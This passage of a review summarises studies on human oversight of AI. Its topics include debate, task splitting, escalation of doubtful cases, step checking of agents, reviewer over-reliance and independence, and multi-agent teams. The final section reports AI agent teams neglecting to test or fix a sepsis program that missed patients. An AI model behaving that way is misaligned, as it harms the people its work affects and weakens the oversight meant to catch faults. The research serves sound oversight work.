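*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Across five experiments with 507 people, judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read the arguments, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, so only 41.3% chose correctly at first. After a debate, 57.6% did. In a separate group that heard from a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

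More than two in five judges were still wrong after the debate. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having people discuss the debate added nothing. The debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain the fall. An organisation therefore can't assume that it would keep the benefit if it replaced the human judge with a model.

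*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate raised people's accuracy, from 63.2% to 70.1% on claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Comparing debate with a single adviser can make debate look more useful than it would be in practice. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the adviser argued for the false statement half the time, whereas a real assistant is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the more realistic case. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time and gave them hard questions, 75% of which it answered correctly. Half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall.

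Jain and colleagues tested a one-round version of debate with people checking facts. Showing them two opposing AI reports made no detectable difference, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The participants could search the web themselves, which may have left less for the debate to add.

### Splitting the task

Christiano and colleagues described in 2018 how people and AI could answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. In 2021 Wu and colleagues applied this to summarising books. People judged summaries of short passages, and then summaries of those summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book.

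For a benefits letter, the AI could list the payment amount, the deadline, the appeals office and whether the letter answers the question. It would check each item, pass the ones it was unsure of to a reviewer, and combine the results. But the list could be incomplete, so a letter could get every listed fact right and still omit an exception that applies to the person who asked.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this approach on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was especially unsure about. The model split each question into parts, and people answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%. This raised people's accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Each gain comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the estimates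 are imprecise.

Splitting the task into parts made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A person could have checked every part correctly and still missed the deception.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

When an AI settles the clear cases and passes on the rest, the improvement over the AI alone is

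gain = share passed on × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Jain and colleagues measured this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

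Without that help, the gain took a lot of human time. An average of 5.5 people judged each sentence, at about 25 judgements an hour, so 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours. That produced about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for every two hours of work. The AI treated the other 1,638 sentences as clear, so they were not escalated to a person, but about 125 of its verdicts on them were wrong. Those were more than half of its mistakes.

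Xu and colleagues found that escalating doubtful questions to people barely improved accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of questions alone, and accuracy was 69.3% when people took over the doubtful ones. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even escalating exactly the right questions could not have raised accuracy above 77.8%. The questions were also poorly chosen, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

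Other models have been better at finding likely errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) used GPT-4o to answer questions about medical images, and 69.9% of its answers were right. If people checked a random 30% of the answers and corrected every error they found, accuracy would reach 78.9%. If they instead checked the 30% that an AI rated most likely to be wrong, accuracy would reach between 85.7% and 87.9%, depending on which AI did the rating. GPT-4o picked out its own errors about as well as most of the other models did.

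Before relying on an AI to decide which cases people should review, a team can have reviewers check a random sample of the cases the AI marks as clear. If errors are nearly as common in these as in the cases it marks as doubtful, the AI's confidence is not a useful guide to what people should read.

### Checking every step or only some

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and checking each one can take more effort than doing the work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking an agent on 500 software repair tasks. In the paper's method, a small model scores the agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one.

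| What gets checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 times |
| Selected steps, by the small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 times |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 times |

Checking every step more than tripled the cost without solving more tasks. The result was much the same for a second agent, which solved 72.6% of tasks with no checking, 74.3% with selected checks and 72.7% with a check at every step. Checking every step cost 3.99 times as much for this agent.

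One reason may be that the checker also makes mistakes. If it replaced a good action with a worse one in 2% of its checks, checking all of a task's roughly 46 steps would introduce about one bad action. Checking only selected steps would rarely introduce any. But checking selected steps gained only about nine tasks in 500, and repeated runs varied by about a percentage point. The cost figures also exclude running the small model.

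No people took part in these tests, but which steps are checked matters for a human reviewer too. In a preliminary test by Zou and colleagues, checking only the steps just before the agent finished gave most of the benefit, while checking at regular intervals did not. A person with time for two checks per task might do better to look just before the agent submits its work than at two arbitrary points.

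### When a machine has checked first

Fahn and Li argue that people check less carefully after an algorithm has made an initial check, because further checking seems less worthwhile. Checking less is partly reasonable. If an AI removes 70% of the errors, the share of wrong answers among those left falls from 10% to about 3%. With the same costs as before, Lijo's formula then gives a best checking time of 6.7 minutes instead of 12.3. But the formula assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to find as the ones the AI removed, and they are probably harder to find.

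People can relax much more than that. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
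|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If letter reviewers behaved the same way, only the very experienced ones would stay above the one-third break-even point in the earlier example. The experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice and didn't test a real product's performance, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

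Passing an automatic test may have a similar effect on programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks, the automatic checks missed the fault. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers fixed the fault in 28 of those tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

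Every task had automatic checks, so the study can't show how many faults programmers would have found without them. It does show that a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check. The time spent on a task was a better sign of whether the programmer had caught the fault. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

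Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

Doing their own research doesn't necessarily protect people from a model's errors either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants searched the web to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

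### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

Having the AI explain its verdict often fails to prevent over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict were less accurate than unassisted people when the verdict was wrong.

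Another option is to make reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this a form of "cognitive forcing". The order may matter, since *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people more when they came before the reviews. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions, forcing methods have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have. But three such methods failed among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

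Doctors have also done well when the AI went first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested structured ways of working with AI. The 70 clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. An earlier trial in 2024 had found little benefit from less structured access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, although the model alone did much better than either group.

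In that trial, the AI could rely too much on the clinician. The Brighter Side of News reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses fully matched the clinician's first three in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it had not. An AI that has seen the reviewer's verdict may therefore provide little independent evidence. A team that wants two separate opinions should have the AI and the reviewer each record one before seeing the other's.

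A reviewer who judges the letter before seeing the AI's opinion stays independent of it but still needs the full 12 minutes. Judging the letter first, like adding a second human check, makes most sense for answers such as those about appeal deadlines.

Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict is a less risky compromise. In the study by Jain and colleagues, search results and quotes raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's undisclosed verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the benefit.

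An AI can also give evidence for and against every option instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people who had to pick the law that a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, people's odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times higher with this balanced evidence than with an ordinary recommendation and explanation. If 20% would have chosen correctly with the recommendation, about 73% would with the balanced evidence. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 4 to 28 times), but even the low end is a large effect.

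Offering people more than one AI answer is not enough to help them correct the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

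A method that works at first may stop working. In the study by Jain and colleagues, fact-checkers' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% after they gained experience. The evidence then no longer helped them, and a full report with the AI's verdict and confidence made them perform worse.

The organisation should therefore keep measuring how much its reviewers relax when the AI has passed an answer. It could plant 50 known errors in such answers and compare the share that reviewers catch with the share they catch without AI help. If they catch only ten of the 50, they are probably below the one-third break-even point, and the organisation should change what the AI shows them or stop showing it.

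### Teams in which no agent is responsible

Adding more AI checkers can also lead each one to check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

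Teams of agents did worse than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

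Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the link was weaker in the news task. The researchers also relied on an AI to read the transcripts and identify the behaviours.

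Extra review did not reliably help, whether it came from fellow coders, separate reviewers or the manager. Neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Appointing a safety lead without the written requirements helped less consistently. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built from other models might respond differently.

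An organisation that uses separate agents to check a letter's dates, amounts and wording could run into the same problem, because each agent might pass its own part of a letter that answers the wrong question. One agent should read the finished letter and have the authority to hold it back, and the reviewer who approves the letter should know which faults no agent was asked to look for.
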